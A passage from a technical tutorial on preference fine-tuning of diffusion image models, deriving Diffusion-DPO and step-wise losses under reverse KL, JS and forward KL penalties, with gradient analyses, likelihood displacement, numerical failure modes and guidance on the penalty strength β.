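Swapping the two models leaves m unchanged, so reverse and forward KL are equal for a single step. Over a whole path, they differ only in which model's noisy images are used for the average. Reverse KL averages m over the trained model's paths, and forward KL averages it over the reference model's paths. Reverse KL is more complicated to train with because the weights θ affect both m and the noisy images the model visits. Differentiating only the squared differences leaves out the effect on the images.

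The mean is a linear function of the predicted noise, so m is also a weight times ||ε_θ − ε_ref||², the squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions. For flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise, the squared difference in velocity replaces this term. Passaro and colleagues note that many implementations weight the steps by a rule of thumb and evaluate the difference on artificially noised images rather than on the sampler's paths, which makes the result correspond less closely to KL.

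The result also depends on the sampler and on guidance. As σₜ shrinks, m grows without limit, and for a deterministic sampler the path KL is infinite unless the two models agree exactly. If fine-tuning changes only the prediction with the prompt, guidance multiplies the difference in predictions by w and the step KL by w². At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the step KL at a given noisy image is about 56 times its value without guidance.

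Finally, m doesn't depend on the direction of a shift. A shift that turns one plausible picture into another raises m as much as an equally long shift towards something that isn't a picture at all. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small model whose training data lie on a circle in a 32-dimensional space. Training with DPO moved the model's samples towards the preferred half of the circle, but also pushed many of them off it.

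### Small shifts and enormous ratios

Suppose fine-tuning shifts the mean of every number in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent by 0.01 standard deviations at each step, which nobody would notice in a single value. With 16,384 numbers, the step KL is

16,384 × 0.01² / 2 ≈ 0.82

and over 50 such steps the path KL is about 41.

The log ratio of a path drawn from the trained model is then Gaussian with mean 41 and variance 82, because each step adds m to the mean and 2m to the variance, as calculated above. A typical path is e⁴¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, times as likely under the trained model as under the reference. The ratio also varies widely between paths, with 95% of them falling between roughly e²³ and e⁵⁹.

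KL can handle this because it uses only the logarithm, but a bounded divergence cannot. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (Ding, Daskalakis and Feizi, 2020) relates JS to another f-divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, which equals 1 − E_ref[√u]. The textbook JS divergence is at least log 2 times the squared Hellinger distance. For these paths E_ref[√u] is e^(−41/4), or about 0.00004, so JS is above 99.99% of its maximum.

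Doubling every shift to 0.02 would quadruple the path KL to 164 but barely change JS. A JS penalty on whole paths therefore does almost nothing to limit further change once the model has moved this far. The path JS also gives no information about the finished images, because the upper bound it provides is the largest value JS can take. Keeping the path KL near 1, where JS still changes noticeably, would require shifts of about 0.0016 standard deviations in this example.

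### Deriving the Diffusion-DPO loss

Wallace and colleagues use exact steps, bounds and approximations to turn the usual objective into a loss made up only of noise-prediction errors.

"Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization" first replaces the KL between images with the KL between paths, the denoising sequences that produce the images. The KL between paths is at least as large, so the new objective is a lower bound on the old one. The paper also introduces a reward R for whole paths and defines the reward of an image as the average of R over the trained model's paths that end at that image.

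The substitution behind DPO carries over to paths exactly, with β log u(path) standing in for R:

L = −E log σ( β E[log u(winner's path)] − β E[log u(loser's path)] )

The inner averages are over the paths by which the trained model could have produced each image. Splitting log u into steps is also exact. The sum over T steps equals T times the average over a randomly chosen step t, so training can use one step at a time, provided that the average over steps can move outside the logarithm.

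Since −log σ is convex, moving the averages over t and over noisy images outside it gives an upper bound on the loss, by Jensen's inequality. Minimising this bound is legitimate, but it may not be tight. If the argument of σ is 4 at half of the steps and −4 at the other half, the original loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69, whereas the bound is 2.02. Values of opposite sign at different steps therefore raise the training loss for a pair even if they average to zero.

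The remaining obstacle is obtaining the noisy images. The trained model's own posterior, meaning the distribution of paths it would have taken to a given picture, is intractable, so Wallace and colleagues substitute the noising process, which produces xₜ from x₀ in one draw. The error from this approximation can go in either direction. It would be zero if the model perfectly reversed the noising, but the preference loss doesn't ensure that the model keeps doing so. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) describes the stepwise objective as an upper bound, and *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization* puts an inequality sign before a formula that already uses noised images, but Jensen's inequality justifies the sign only before the substitution.

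After it, the rest is mostly algebra. Let q be the Gaussian distribution of xₜ₋₁ under the noising process when both xₜ and x₀ are known. Averaging the log ratio of a step over q gives

E_q[log p_θ − log p_ref] = KL(q || p_ref) − KL(q || p_θ) = wₜ ( ||ε − ε_ref||² − ||ε − ε_θ||² )

where ε is the noise actually added and wₜ is a weight that depends only on the noise schedule. The published derivation takes the average over xₜ₋₁ outside −log σ in one line and has it inside again in the next, which Jensen's inequality does not permit in that direction. The slip is harmless, because keeping that average inside from the start leads to the same formula.

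The last change is to the weights. For noise predictions, Li and Dong give

wₜ = bₜ² / (2 (1 − bₜ)(1 − aₜ) σₜ²)

where bₜ is the variance of the noise added at step t and aₜ is the share of the clean image's variance that remains after t steps. In a standard schedule, bₜ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. If σₜ² equals bₜ, the weight is 0.5 at the final, almost clean step of generation and only about 0.005 at its lowest, in the middle of the path. Wallace and colleagues use a constant instead, as image pretraining usually does. That is a choice rather than a consequence of the derivation, and it changes the relative importance of some steps a hundredfold.

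Writing e_θ and e_ref for the two models' squared errors in predicting the noise, the final loss is

L = −E log σ( −β [ (e_θ − e_ref) for the winner − (e_θ − e_ref) for the loser ] )

The β here includes T and the constant weight, so its value differs from that of β in the original objective. The loss falls when the trained model denoises the winner better than the reference does, or the loser worse. Each evaluation needs one random step and one noise sample per image.

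### Forward KL from a set of images

The same noising process gives a simpler route to forward KL, because forward KL averages over images that already exist. For images drawn from some dataset,

KL(data || p_θ) ≤ Σₜ E[ wₜ ||ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)||² ] + terms that do not depend on θ

apart from the last step of generation, which needs a separate reconstruction term. This is the ordinary denoising loss with the weights left in, and computing it never requires sampling from the trained model. *PAPT++* (2026), on image generation for classifiers that must handle unfamiliar kinds of picture, sets out the terms in a proof of the same bound.

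If the reference model generated the dataset, the left side is the forward KL penalty, KL(p_ref || p_θ). A related calculation shows how the denoising loss keeps the models together. Suppose ε_ref is the best possible prediction of the noise, given xₜ, for the reference model's own images. Then

E||ε − ε_θ||² = E||ε − ε_ref||² + E||ε_ref − ε_θ||²

and only the final term depends on the trained model. Training on the reference model's images therefore pulls the two networks' predictions together, just as a squared penalty on their difference would. Computing the difference directly removes the randomness of ε but requires a second network in memory.

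The bound can be used to rank models but not to calculate the size of the divergence, because the terms that do not depend on θ include the entropy of the dataset, which is unknown. These terms do not affect gradient descent, but they are needed to report how far a model has moved.

### Other divergences do not split

The other divergences are also easy to compute for a single step. As Li and Dong emphasise, the log ratio between two equal-variance Gaussian steps depends only on m, so every f-divergence between them is a function of m alone. The squared Hellinger distance, scaled to match KL at small m, is 4(1 − e^(−m/4)). JS requires a one-dimensional numerical integral.

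The path penalty of Sun and colleagues leads to a preference loss that applies f′ to the product of all the step ratios. For reverse KL, but not for other divergences, the result is a sum over the steps, up to a constant. The table shows this for a path of two steps, with each f′ shifted so that f′(1) = 0.

| Step ratios | Reverse KL, either way | JS, whole path | JS, sum over steps | Forward KL, whole path | Forward KL, sum over steps |
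|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2.20 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 and 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | −1.33 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | −2.20 | −1.61 | −1.39 | −8.00 | −4.00 |

For both JS and forward KL, the sum is above the true value in two rows and below it in the other, so applying f′ step by step gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the original quantity. It defines a new objective, which may work well, but the target distribution derived for the path penalty does not apply to it.

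The forward KL columns are consistent with the chain rule. Forward KL splits into steps when averaged over the reference model's paths, but the preference loss uses its derivative f′, which does not split into steps.

The new objective also loses JS's characteristic upper limit (about 1.39 for the f used here). In the latent example, the JS divergence of one step is about 0.34, so 50 steps add up to 17. Half the path KL would be 20.5, so the sum behaves much more like a half-strength KL penalty than like a bounded divergence.

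Finer steps bring the two even closer. With the same total path KL spread over 500 steps, the JS sum is 20.1. For small m, every smooth f-divergence is approximately f″(1) times m, so in the limit of infinitely many steps the choice of f affects only the strength of the penalty. Li and Dong conclude the same about their denoising losses, which differ noticeably only where the mismatch is large.

Their experiments concern pretraining, where mismatches can be large because some of the data are corrupted. They replaced 30% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with damaged versions. FID, a distance between generated and real images, fell from 93.0 to 77.5 when they replaced KL with the divergence that most strongly discounts large errors. Each divergence had three runs, with standard deviations of 29.6 for KL and 19.7 for the alternative, so the difference could easily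 be due to chance.

Several results come close to relating the divergences at individual steps to the divergence between whole paths. Li and Dong prove that the sum over steps approximates the path divergence when all mismatches are small and the steps' density ratios are uncorrelated. Their theorem requires the total mismatch along the path to go to zero, whereas in the latent example it is 41. Ding and colleagues prove that for JS on any Markov chain, including a diffusion path, the path divergence is at most 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44 times the sum of the JS divergences between the two models' distributions of neighbouring pairs (xₜ, xₜ₋₁). But the distribution of such a pair includes the distribution of xₜ, so computing these terms again involves the intractable integral. Estimating them would require discriminators, networks trained to tell the two models' noisy images apart.

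JS is also at most a quarter of the sum of the reverse and forward KLs, both of which split into sums over the denoising steps. But training on that bound means using a KL penalty again. Even a perfect bound on the path JS would be of little use in the latent example, because the path JS is already at its maximum there.

In *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, Ou, Si and colleagues (2026) use a sum over steps to bound a different quantity, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio between the target and the trained model. This logarithm is a sum of T terms, one per step, so its variance is at most T times the sum of their variances. The target is still that of reverse KL, and the gradient on the model's own samples is also the same. The method therefore changes how training reaches the target without changing the penalty.

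Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, avoid the split altogether. They take the whole log ratio between the trained model and a target, Δ, and minimise

∫₀^Δ (f′(eˢ) − f′(1)) ds

For reverse KL, the loss is Δ²/2. On the model's own samples, the loss has the same average gradient as the chosen f-divergence. On other samples, its minimum is still at the target, provided the samples cover everything the target can produce. The choice of f determines how the model is fitted to the target, which has to be defined separately. The loss couples all the steps of a path, so training can no longer pick one step at random and ignore the rest.

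An exact formula for images exists too. For two image distributions, p and q, that undergo the same noising process, *Uni-Instruct* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) writes D_f(q, p) as an integral over noise levels of the weighted squared difference between their scores. The scores are the gradients of the log densities, which a denoising network learns. The weight is u² f″(u), where u is q's density at the noisy image divided by p's. For KL, the weight is u, which is equivalent to averaging over q's noisy images instead of p's. For JS, the weight is u/(1 + u), and u is unknown. *Uni-Instruct* uses the formula to train one-step image generators, but its loss still contains u, so an implementation must estimate it. Nobody has yet turned these results into a preference loss that uses one random step at a time and provably bounds a JS penalty on paths.

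### Continuous time

Letting the steps become infinitely short turns the sampler into a stochastic differential equation and fine-tuning into a control problem. Tang (2024), in *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control*, writes the trained sampler as the reference sampler plus an extra push u_t, called the control (a different quantity from the density ratio u). In a short time h, the control moves the mean by u_t h while the noise has variance σ²h. The step formula gives |u_t|²h/(2σ²), and adding up the steps gives

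KL over paths = E[ ½ ∫ |u_t/σ(t)|² dt ] + KL(starting distribution || noise)

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the same integral without the starting term. The optimal control is σ²/β times the gradient of a value function, which gives the highest value of reward minus penalty attainable from each noisy image onwards.

The earlier result that penalising paths and penalising images lead to the same optimum depends on the starting term. In Tang's solution, the model also reweights the initial noise, favouring starting points that lead to good images. Ordinary samplers always start from a standard Gaussian, so the paths from each starting point get their own normalising constant and the images no longer follow the target exactly. The error disappears if the finished image is independent of the starting noise, but it can be substantial if the sampler adds little noise along the way. *Fine-Tuning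 Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) avoids the problem by selecting complete images from the reference model according to their reward and training on them, which implicitly penalises the KL between images.

Tang also lacks a chain rule for a general f, so an f-divergence between the controlled and reference processes doesn't reduce to a cost that accumulates over time. *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (2026) replaces |u_t|² with a more general running cost. This cost is additive by construction, but it defines a new family of penalties and doesn't compute the JS divergence between paths.

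Tang's own solution is to keep the KL penalty on paths, with strength 1, and move f into the reward:

r_f(x₀) = log (f′)⁻¹( r(x₀)/β )

This leaves out the constant λ, and Tang acknowledges that the result is no longer the optimum for the f-divergence. Where (f′)⁻¹ is undefined, he uses the inverse of −f′ instead. For forward KL, whose f′ is negative, this makes the probability of an image proportional to p_ref/r, so better images become rarer. In the earlier example with three images, if 1 is added to each reward to avoid dividing by zero, the share of the best image falls from 0.20 under the reference model to 0.09.

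Tang leaves open whether a control problem can produce the true optimum for an f-divergence. Keeping λ in place is enough to do it. With

r_f(x₀) = log (f′)⁻¹( (r(x₀) − λ)/β )

the reverse KL optimum at strength 1 is p_ref · exp(r_f), which is exactly the optimum that the chosen f would give. For forward KL in the three-image example, λ is 2.353 and the new rewards are −0.86, −0.30 and 1.04. Multiplying the reference probabilities by their exponentials gives 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, as before.

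To estimate λ for each prompt, one can generate images from the reference model, score them and search for the value at which the average of (f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β) is 1. When β is small, that average depends on a few high-reward images that a modest sample may miss. This problem is especially serious for forward KL, because r_f is undefined for any image whose reward exceeds λ, and training is designed to find such images.

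## Writing the training loss for a chosen divergence

A preference pair involves only the difference between two rewards, so the constant λ in the relation r = β f′(u) + λ cancels. Let X₁ be the winner's density ratio and X₂ the loser's. Substituting their rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss

L = −E log σ( β f′(X₁) − β f′(X₂) )

Wang and colleagues derived this loss for text. Sun and colleagues extended it to images, where X₁ and X₂ are the ratios for whole denoising paths. The difference inside σ is the margin, and training lowers the loss by increasing this margin.

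Wang and colleagues required a convex f whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that f need not be convex. If f′(u) has a limit as u goes to 0, the substitution is valid exactly when that limit is minus infinity. One drawback of this condition is that every valid f gives the loser a reward with no lower limit, so a model can always widen the margin by making the loser less likely.

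The log ratio s = log X is easier to work with. The middle column of the table gives the margin in terms of the ratios, and the last column gives g(s) = f′(eˢ), up to a constant, which is the form to put in code.

| Penalty | Margin | g(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β log(X₁/X₂) | s |
| α-divergence | (β/α)(X₂^(−α) − X₁^(−α)) | (1 − e^(−αs))/α |
| Forward KL | β(1/X₂ − 1/X₁) | −e^(−s) |
| JS | β log[X₁(1 + X₂) / (X₂(1 + X₁))] | log 2 − log(1 + e^(−s)) |

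### A loss for single denoising steps

Sun and colleagues avoided the intractable distribution over each picture's possible paths in their experiments by building on Step-aware Preference Optimization (SPO), a method from *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). SPO compares the possible results of a single denoising step. It draws several slightly cleaner candidates from one noisy image, and a preference model trained on noisy images picks the best as the winner and the worst as the loser.

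One round of training looks like this, with `softplus(z)` standing for log(1 + eᶻ):

```
for each prompt c:
    x = Gaussian noise
    for each step t, from noisy to clean:
        draw k candidates from N(mu_theta(x, t, c), sigma_t^2 I)
        if t <= 750:
            w, l = best and worst candidates
            store (x, t, c, w, l)
        x = one candidate chosen at random

for each stored (x, t, c, w, l):
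    s_w = (|w - mu_ref|^2 - |w - mu_theta|^2) / (2 sigma_t^2)
    s_l = (|l - mu_ref|^2 - |l - mu_theta|^2) / (2 sigma_t^2)
    loss = softplus(-beta * (g(s_w) - g(s_l)))
```

Using a different divergence requires changing only g in the loss. However, this stepwise loss has the same target as the path penalty only for reverse KL.

Liang and colleagues used four candidates, 20 sampling steps, β = 10 and 10 epochs on 4,000 prompts. They skipped the noisiest quarter of the process (t above 750 out of 1,000) because such images are hard to compare. Training that always continued from the winner lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 20.53 to 17.87, whereas choosing the next x at random raised it to 21.43. The sampler must add noise at every step, since otherwise σₜ is zero and the log ratio is undefined. Liang and colleagues therefore rule SPO out for flow-matching models such as Stable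 Diffusion 3.

### Gradients in ratios and in log ratios

Let h = 1 − σ(margin), the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong choice. Differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂X₁ = −β h f″(X₁) and ∂L/∂X₂ = β h f″(X₂)

Sun and colleagues divide the first by the second. The common factor cancels, leaving a quotient of size f″(X₁)/f″(X₂). For X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 0.5, this is 0.25 under reverse KL, 0.125 under JS and 0.0625 under forward KL. They conclude that all these losses lower the loser faster than they raise the winner, with the largest imbalance under forward KL and the smallest under reverse KL.

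However, the network doesn't change X directly. Its output shifts the mean of a Gaussian step, and the log ratio s responds at a rate that does not depend on X. A small change in s changes X by X times as much, so the same shift moves a ratio of 2 four times as far as a ratio of 0.5. Differentiating with respect to s removes this effect:

∂L/∂s₁ = −β h X₁ f″(X₁) and ∂L/∂s₂ = β h X₂ f″(X₂)

The weight X f″(X) is 1 for reverse KL, X^(−α) for the α-family, 1/X for forward KL and 1/(1 + X) for JS. At the same two ratios, the comparison becomes:

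| Penalty | Winner/loser gradient in X | Weight on winner's s | Weight on loser's s | Winner/loser gradient in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| JS | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Forward KL | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The order stays the same, but reverse KL pushes both images equally hard. JS weakens the push on a winner whose ratio has already risen. For a loser whose ratio is close to zero, the JS weight approaches 1, the same as under reverse KL.

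In SPO, the effect on the predicted mean μ_θ is easy to picture because both candidates come from the same Gaussian. Reverse KL pushes the mean in the direction w − l, from the loser towards the winner. JS pushes it in the direction

(w − μ_θ)/(1 + X₁) − (l − μ_θ)/(1 + X₂)

With the ratios in the table, the movement away from the loser counts twice as much as the movement towards the winner.

These comparisons assume that the winner has the higher ratio. Sun and colleagues state as fact that this holds for any pair, and that winners' ratios tend to rise above 1 and losers' ratios to fall below it. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a measurement that casts doubt on the first claim. The reward implied by a Diffusion-DPO model ranked the winner higher in only 48% of pairs, slightly below chance. A modified training method raised this to 60%.

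The second part is doubtful for SPO, where the candidates come from the model being trained. In the earlier latent example, about 74% of fresh candidates have ratios above 1 before the preference model is used to select any, so many losers must also start with ratios above 1.

When a pair is in the wrong order, the gradient ratios flip. With X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 2, the gradient on the winner's log ratio is twice as large in magnitude as the gradient on the loser's under JS, and four times as large under forward KL. Such pairs also have the largest h, so they contribute much of the total gradient. A theorem that covers only correctly ordered pairs therefore leaves out much of how these losses behave in training.

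### Where the winner's reward levels off

Under JS, the winner's reward is β log(2X₁/(1 + X₁)), which is zero at X₁ = 1 and cannot exceed β log 2, about 0.69β. Forward KL also caps the reward, at β above its value at X₁ = 1, and the α-family caps it at β/α, but reverse KL has no cap.

A low ceiling matters when β is small. With β = 1 and the loser at its reference probability, raising the winner's probability under JS cannot bring the predicted chance of the right choice above 2/3. To reach 95%, the loser must fall to less than 0.056 of its reference probability, however probable the winner becomes. Reverse KL could reach 95% with the loser unchanged by raising the winner to 19 times its reference probability. With β = 10, the ceiling hardly matters, since JS can reach 95% with the loser unchanged by raising the winner to about 2.04 times its reference probability.

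The ceiling would be a much worse problem if the loss used whole paths of freshly generated images. With path log ratios around 41, as in the latent example, both rewards are very close to the ceiling, whichever image people preferred. The margin and the weights on both images are then close to zero, so training stalls with the loss near log 2. Using single steps keeps the ratios in a range where JS gives a usable gradient.

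### Smoothness and the role of β

In the conference version of their paper, Sun and colleagues plot the loss against X₁ and X₂ at β = 10 and judge the JS surface the smoothest. They infer from its shape that JS training is more stable and does not merely eliminate losers.

We can check the first part by computing the loss's curvature in the log ratios. At the start of training, with both ratios at 1 and β = 10, the largest curvature is 50 under reverse KL and about 12.6 under JS, so the JS surface is flatter there. But reverse KL with β = 5 has a curvature of 12.5, so nearly all of the difference comes from JS being half as strong near the reference. The advantage also fades if both images lose probability. With β = 10, the JS curvature rises to about 45 when both log ratios are −3.

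The inference about losers is harder to accept. Sun and colleagues' own gradient ratios imply that, in a correctly ordered pair, JS puts a larger share of the gradient on the loser than reverse KL does. They also expect JS to help when the loser's ratio nears zero and the gradient on the winner shrinks toward zero. But with β = 1, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.01, the gradient on the winner's log ratio is 0.0099 under reverse KL and 0.0097 under JS, which is practically the same.

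The other claim is that β should exceed 1. As X₂ goes to 0 with β below 1, the derivative with respect to X₁ vanishes while the derivative with respect to X₂ grows without limit, under both reverse KL and JS. Sun and colleagues read this as training that only unlearns losers, and say that their β of 10 mitigates it. (The formula they print for the JS derivative with respect to X₂ has the wrong sign, but the limit is right.) In log ratios, the threshold at 1 disappears. Under reverse KL, both derivatives have size βh, with

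h = X₂^β / (X₁^β + X₂^β)

which goes to zero for every positive β. The infinite derivative arises only because a tiny change in X₂ is a large proportional change when X₂ is itself tiny.

A larger β helps limit how far the loser's ratio falls, but the effect is gradual, with no threshold at β = 1. Under reverse KL, with the winner's ratio held at X₁ = 1, the gradient on the loser's log ratio shrinks to 1% of β at X₂ = 0.63 for β = 10, at 0.010 for β = 1, and only at about 10⁻²⁰ for β = 0.1. A small β therefore lets the loser's ratio fall very far before the gradient becomes small relative to β.

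The same test changes the ranking of the divergences. At β = 1, the loser falls to 0.005 under JS and 0.010 under reverse KL, but only to 0.13 under forward KL. Forward KL pushes a falling loser hardest at first, but its margin grows so fast that h soon stops the push. Sun and colleagues are right that forward KL and the α-family avoid the runaway at any β, even though their gradient ratios seem to show forward KL pushing losers down hardest.

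At β = 10, training has also practically finished at the point X₁ = 2, X₂ = 0.5. There, h is about one in a million under reverse KL and one in a thousand under JS, so the gradient ratio has little effect on the trained model.

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues suggest that the gradient ratios may have a negligible effect on diversity in image models, because these train for ten or more epochs, while language models usually train for one. That is plausible if training converges to an optimum that does not depend on the path taken. But it may not converge, because a flexible model can keep widening the margins on a fixed set of pairs. In Pipano and colleagues' experiments on text, differences between losses grew over the epochs. However, those experiments measured quality rather than diversity, and SPO draws new candidates in every epoch, so it remains unclear how much the ratios affect diversity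 in Sun and colleagues' models.

### Winners that lose probability

The loss constrains only the margin, so it can decrease while the winner becomes less likely, if the loser's likelihood falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect "likelihood displacement" in language models and notes that it is not necessarily harmful but can be catastrophic.

The same thing happens in diffusion models. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps in *Diffusion-SDPO* and tracked the denoising errors of winners and losers separately. Both errors tended to rise, but the losers' rose faster, so the margin still widened. Image quality could deteriorate as training continued. Denoising error is only a stand-in for probability, but Diffusion-DPO computes its margin from it. A model can still improve overall despite displacement, since human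 judges have preferred Diffusion-DPO models to the models they started from.

Reverse KL puts equal weights on the two log ratios, so unequal weights cannot explain this. One likely reason is that the network can reduce its error on the winner only as far as the noise is predictable, while its error on the loser can grow indefinitely. *Reg-DPO* (2025), on video generation, writes out the gradient of the loss, in which each image's contribution is proportional to its prediction error. The loser's contribution therefore grows as the model gets worse at it, until h becomes small enough to stop the process. Since one network denoises both images, getting worse at the loser can also make it worse at the winner.

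Pairs that share most of their content seem especially risky. *DenseDPO* (2025) examines pairs of videos made by noising and then denoising the same real video. In regions that match real data, the loser's signal typically dominates, and training can make the model "unlearn" the real data distribution.

Switching from reverse KL to JS probably won't stop both ratios from falling, because the JS weights approach those of reverse KL as the ratios shrink. If the log ratio is −3 for the preferred image and −5 for the rejected one, the margin is 1.96β under JS and 2β under reverse KL. Under forward KL it is about 128β, which makes the gradient nearly zero unless β is tiny. Forward KL is therefore more promising than JS when both ratios are falling but the preferred image's ratio remains higher.

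Pipano and colleagues designed an f for this purpose, f(u) = ½(log u)², which gives f′(u) = (log u)/u. They compared it with DPO on a summarisation task, using a language model with 8 billion parameters and β = 0.01. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those of the reference model:

| Epochs | New loss, win rate (%) | DPO, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

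Under DPO, 99.6% of the winners that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under the new loss. The new loss's win rate stayed close to 51%, so it improved little on the reference model, and the experiment mainly shows that it protects against damage.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that f must not have its minimum below u = 1, which excludes u log u, whose minimum is at 1/e. But u log u − u + 1 defines the same divergence and exactly the same DPO loss, and its minimum is at 1. The condition depends on how one writes f, so it cannot determine which losses suffer displacement. A better explanation is that f′ changes very steeply at small ratios, as it does for forward KL. The new f also has a derivative that peaks at u = e and then declines, so the loss pushes down winners and pushes up losers whose ratios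 exceed e (about 2.72). This could do real harm in SPO, where fresh candidates often have ratios above 1.

The more direct remedies leave f alone. Fu and colleagues multiply the loser's gradient by a factor κ. Write G_w and G_l for the gradients of the two denoising errors with respect to the network's weights. A small update then changes the winner's error in proportion to

−( ||G_w||² − κ G_w · G_l )

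To first order, the error does not rise as long as κ is at most ||G_w||² / (G_w · G_l). If the two gradients point in opposing or unrelated directions, any positive κ is safe. Computing the full gradients separately would take a lot of computation, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the network's output and shrink the limit by a fixed safety margin. The guarantee is therefore only approximate in practice. Fu and colleagues report gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and a larger model.

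*PrefPI* (2026), on steering models towards unfamiliar behaviour, caps the loser's term in a Diffusion-DPO baseline and penalises increases in the loser's error beyond the cap. Together with gradient clipping and averaged weights, this made training substantially more stable. *Reg-DPO* adds an ordinary supervised loss. With a cap or an extra loss, training no longer targets the exact optimum for the chosen f, but this is a minor drawback if the model would otherwise lose its ability to generate the winners.

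SPO may be less prone to displacement than Diffusion-DPO. Its two candidates share one noisy input, so the network makes a single prediction for both, and moving that prediction from the loser towards the winner normally raises the winner's density. Updates for other prompts and steps can still lower it again.

### Forward KL as a separate term

Another way to penalise forward KL is to add it to the preference loss, without using f′. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) does this for diffusion models that choose a robot's actions. It starts from the familiar objective, reward minus μ KL(p_ref || p_θ), where μ is the penalty strength, and then treats the two terms separately.

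For the penalty, Shan and colleagues use the denoising loss as a bound, computed on the data that trained the reference model. For the reward, they solve a different problem, maximising reward plus ρ times the model's entropy. Its solution is proportional to exp(r/ρ), so the reward is ρ log p_θ plus a constant, with no reference model in it. If e_θ is the squared error in predicting the noise, the combined loss is

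L = −E log σ( −ρ [ e_θ(winner) − e_θ(loser) ] ) + μ E_data[ e_θ ]

with constant factors absorbed into ρ and μ.

This loss differs from the forward KL loss in the first table, and its minimum is generally not the forward KL target, because its two terms come from different optimisation problems. Its practical advantages are that it needs no exponentials of log ratios and no second network in memory, and that its last term directly counteracts a general rise in denoising error.

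Removing the reference model from the margin could cause problems for images, because some are harder to denoise than others regardless of which ones people prefer. Suppose the denoising error is 100 for an intricate winner and 60 for a plain loser. The margin then starts at −40ρ, and training pushes hard to reverse a difference unrelated to preference. Diffusion-DPO subtracts the reference model's errors, so its margin starts at zero.

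The choice of data also determines what the last term does. Using only the winners, for example, makes the term pull the model towards them, which may be desirable but no longer penalizes the model for leaving the reference. Shan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two sets of control tasks, MetaWorld and D4RL, but these results provide little evidence of how the loss would behave with images.

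### Failures and their signs

The loss can fall even during several of the failures below, so it helps to record the winner's and loser's log ratios separately, along with the denoising error on winners.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Exponentials overflow | The loss or gradient becomes infinite or undefined |
| One pair dominates the batch | Sudden spikes in the gradient norm, mostly with forward KL |
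| The code averages squared errors | All ratios stay close to 1, and changing f has the same effect as changing β |
| The winner's reward saturates | The winner's log ratio is high and its weight is near zero |
| Only the loser moves | The margin widens while the winner's log ratio stays flat |
| Both images lose probability | The margin widens while both log ratios fall and the winner's denoising error rises |

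Overflow comes from computing X before applying f′. The largest number in the common 16-bit floating-point format is 65,504, or about e^11.1, so X overflows at a log ratio of 12. Under JS, the code then divides infinity by infinity. The form in the first table avoids this if a numerically stable softplus function computes log(1 + e^(−s)). Forward KL can't be rewritten this way, because its reward is exponential in s. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, a winner at s = −12 in a wrongly ordered pair gets about 160,000 times the weight it would have under reverse KL. Clipping the gradient norm keeps the update finite, but that pair then determines the direction of the whole batch's update.

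Clamping the log ratios to a fixed range is numerically safer, but it removes the gradient outside that range. This is useful once a loser's log ratio is low enough, but a winner whose log ratio has fallen below the range gets no gradient to raise it again.

Averaging is easier to miss because nothing crashes. Squared-error functions in machine-learning libraries often average over coordinates by default, but computing the log ratio requires the sum. For a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent, averaging divides s by 16,384. This only rescales β under reverse KL, but under any other divergence it also changes the shape of the loss, because a true log ratio of 2 becomes 0.0001 and the corresponding X is almost exactly 1. An experiment meant to compare JS with reverse KL would then only compare two values of β.

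## Setting the penalty's strength and the reference model

A value of β copied from a published run may not suit a different loss. Published values for diffusion models range from 10 to 6,000, and much of that spread comes from factors that some losses include in β and others keep separate.

### What a published β contains

Sun and colleagues set β to 10 in their stepwise training. Wallace and colleagues used 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for Stable Diffusion XL. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* introduces DMPO, which minimizes a different divergence between the model and its target. It lists 2,000 and 6,000 for the same two models, but 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

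The formulas show why these numbers don't share a scale. For whole paths, the margin under reverse KL is β times the difference between two log ratios. A loss that looks at one random step instead has to scale that step up by the number of steps, T:

margin = βT (s_w − s_l)

Here s_w and s_l are the log ratios of the winner's and the loser's step. In Diffusion-DPO, each reduces to wₜ (e_ref − e_θ), the weighted gap between the two models' squared errors in predicting the noise. Stepwise training computes s in full, so its published β stands for βT. Diffusion-DPO and DMPO treat the weight wₜ as a constant and absorb it into β too, so their published β stands for βTwₜ.

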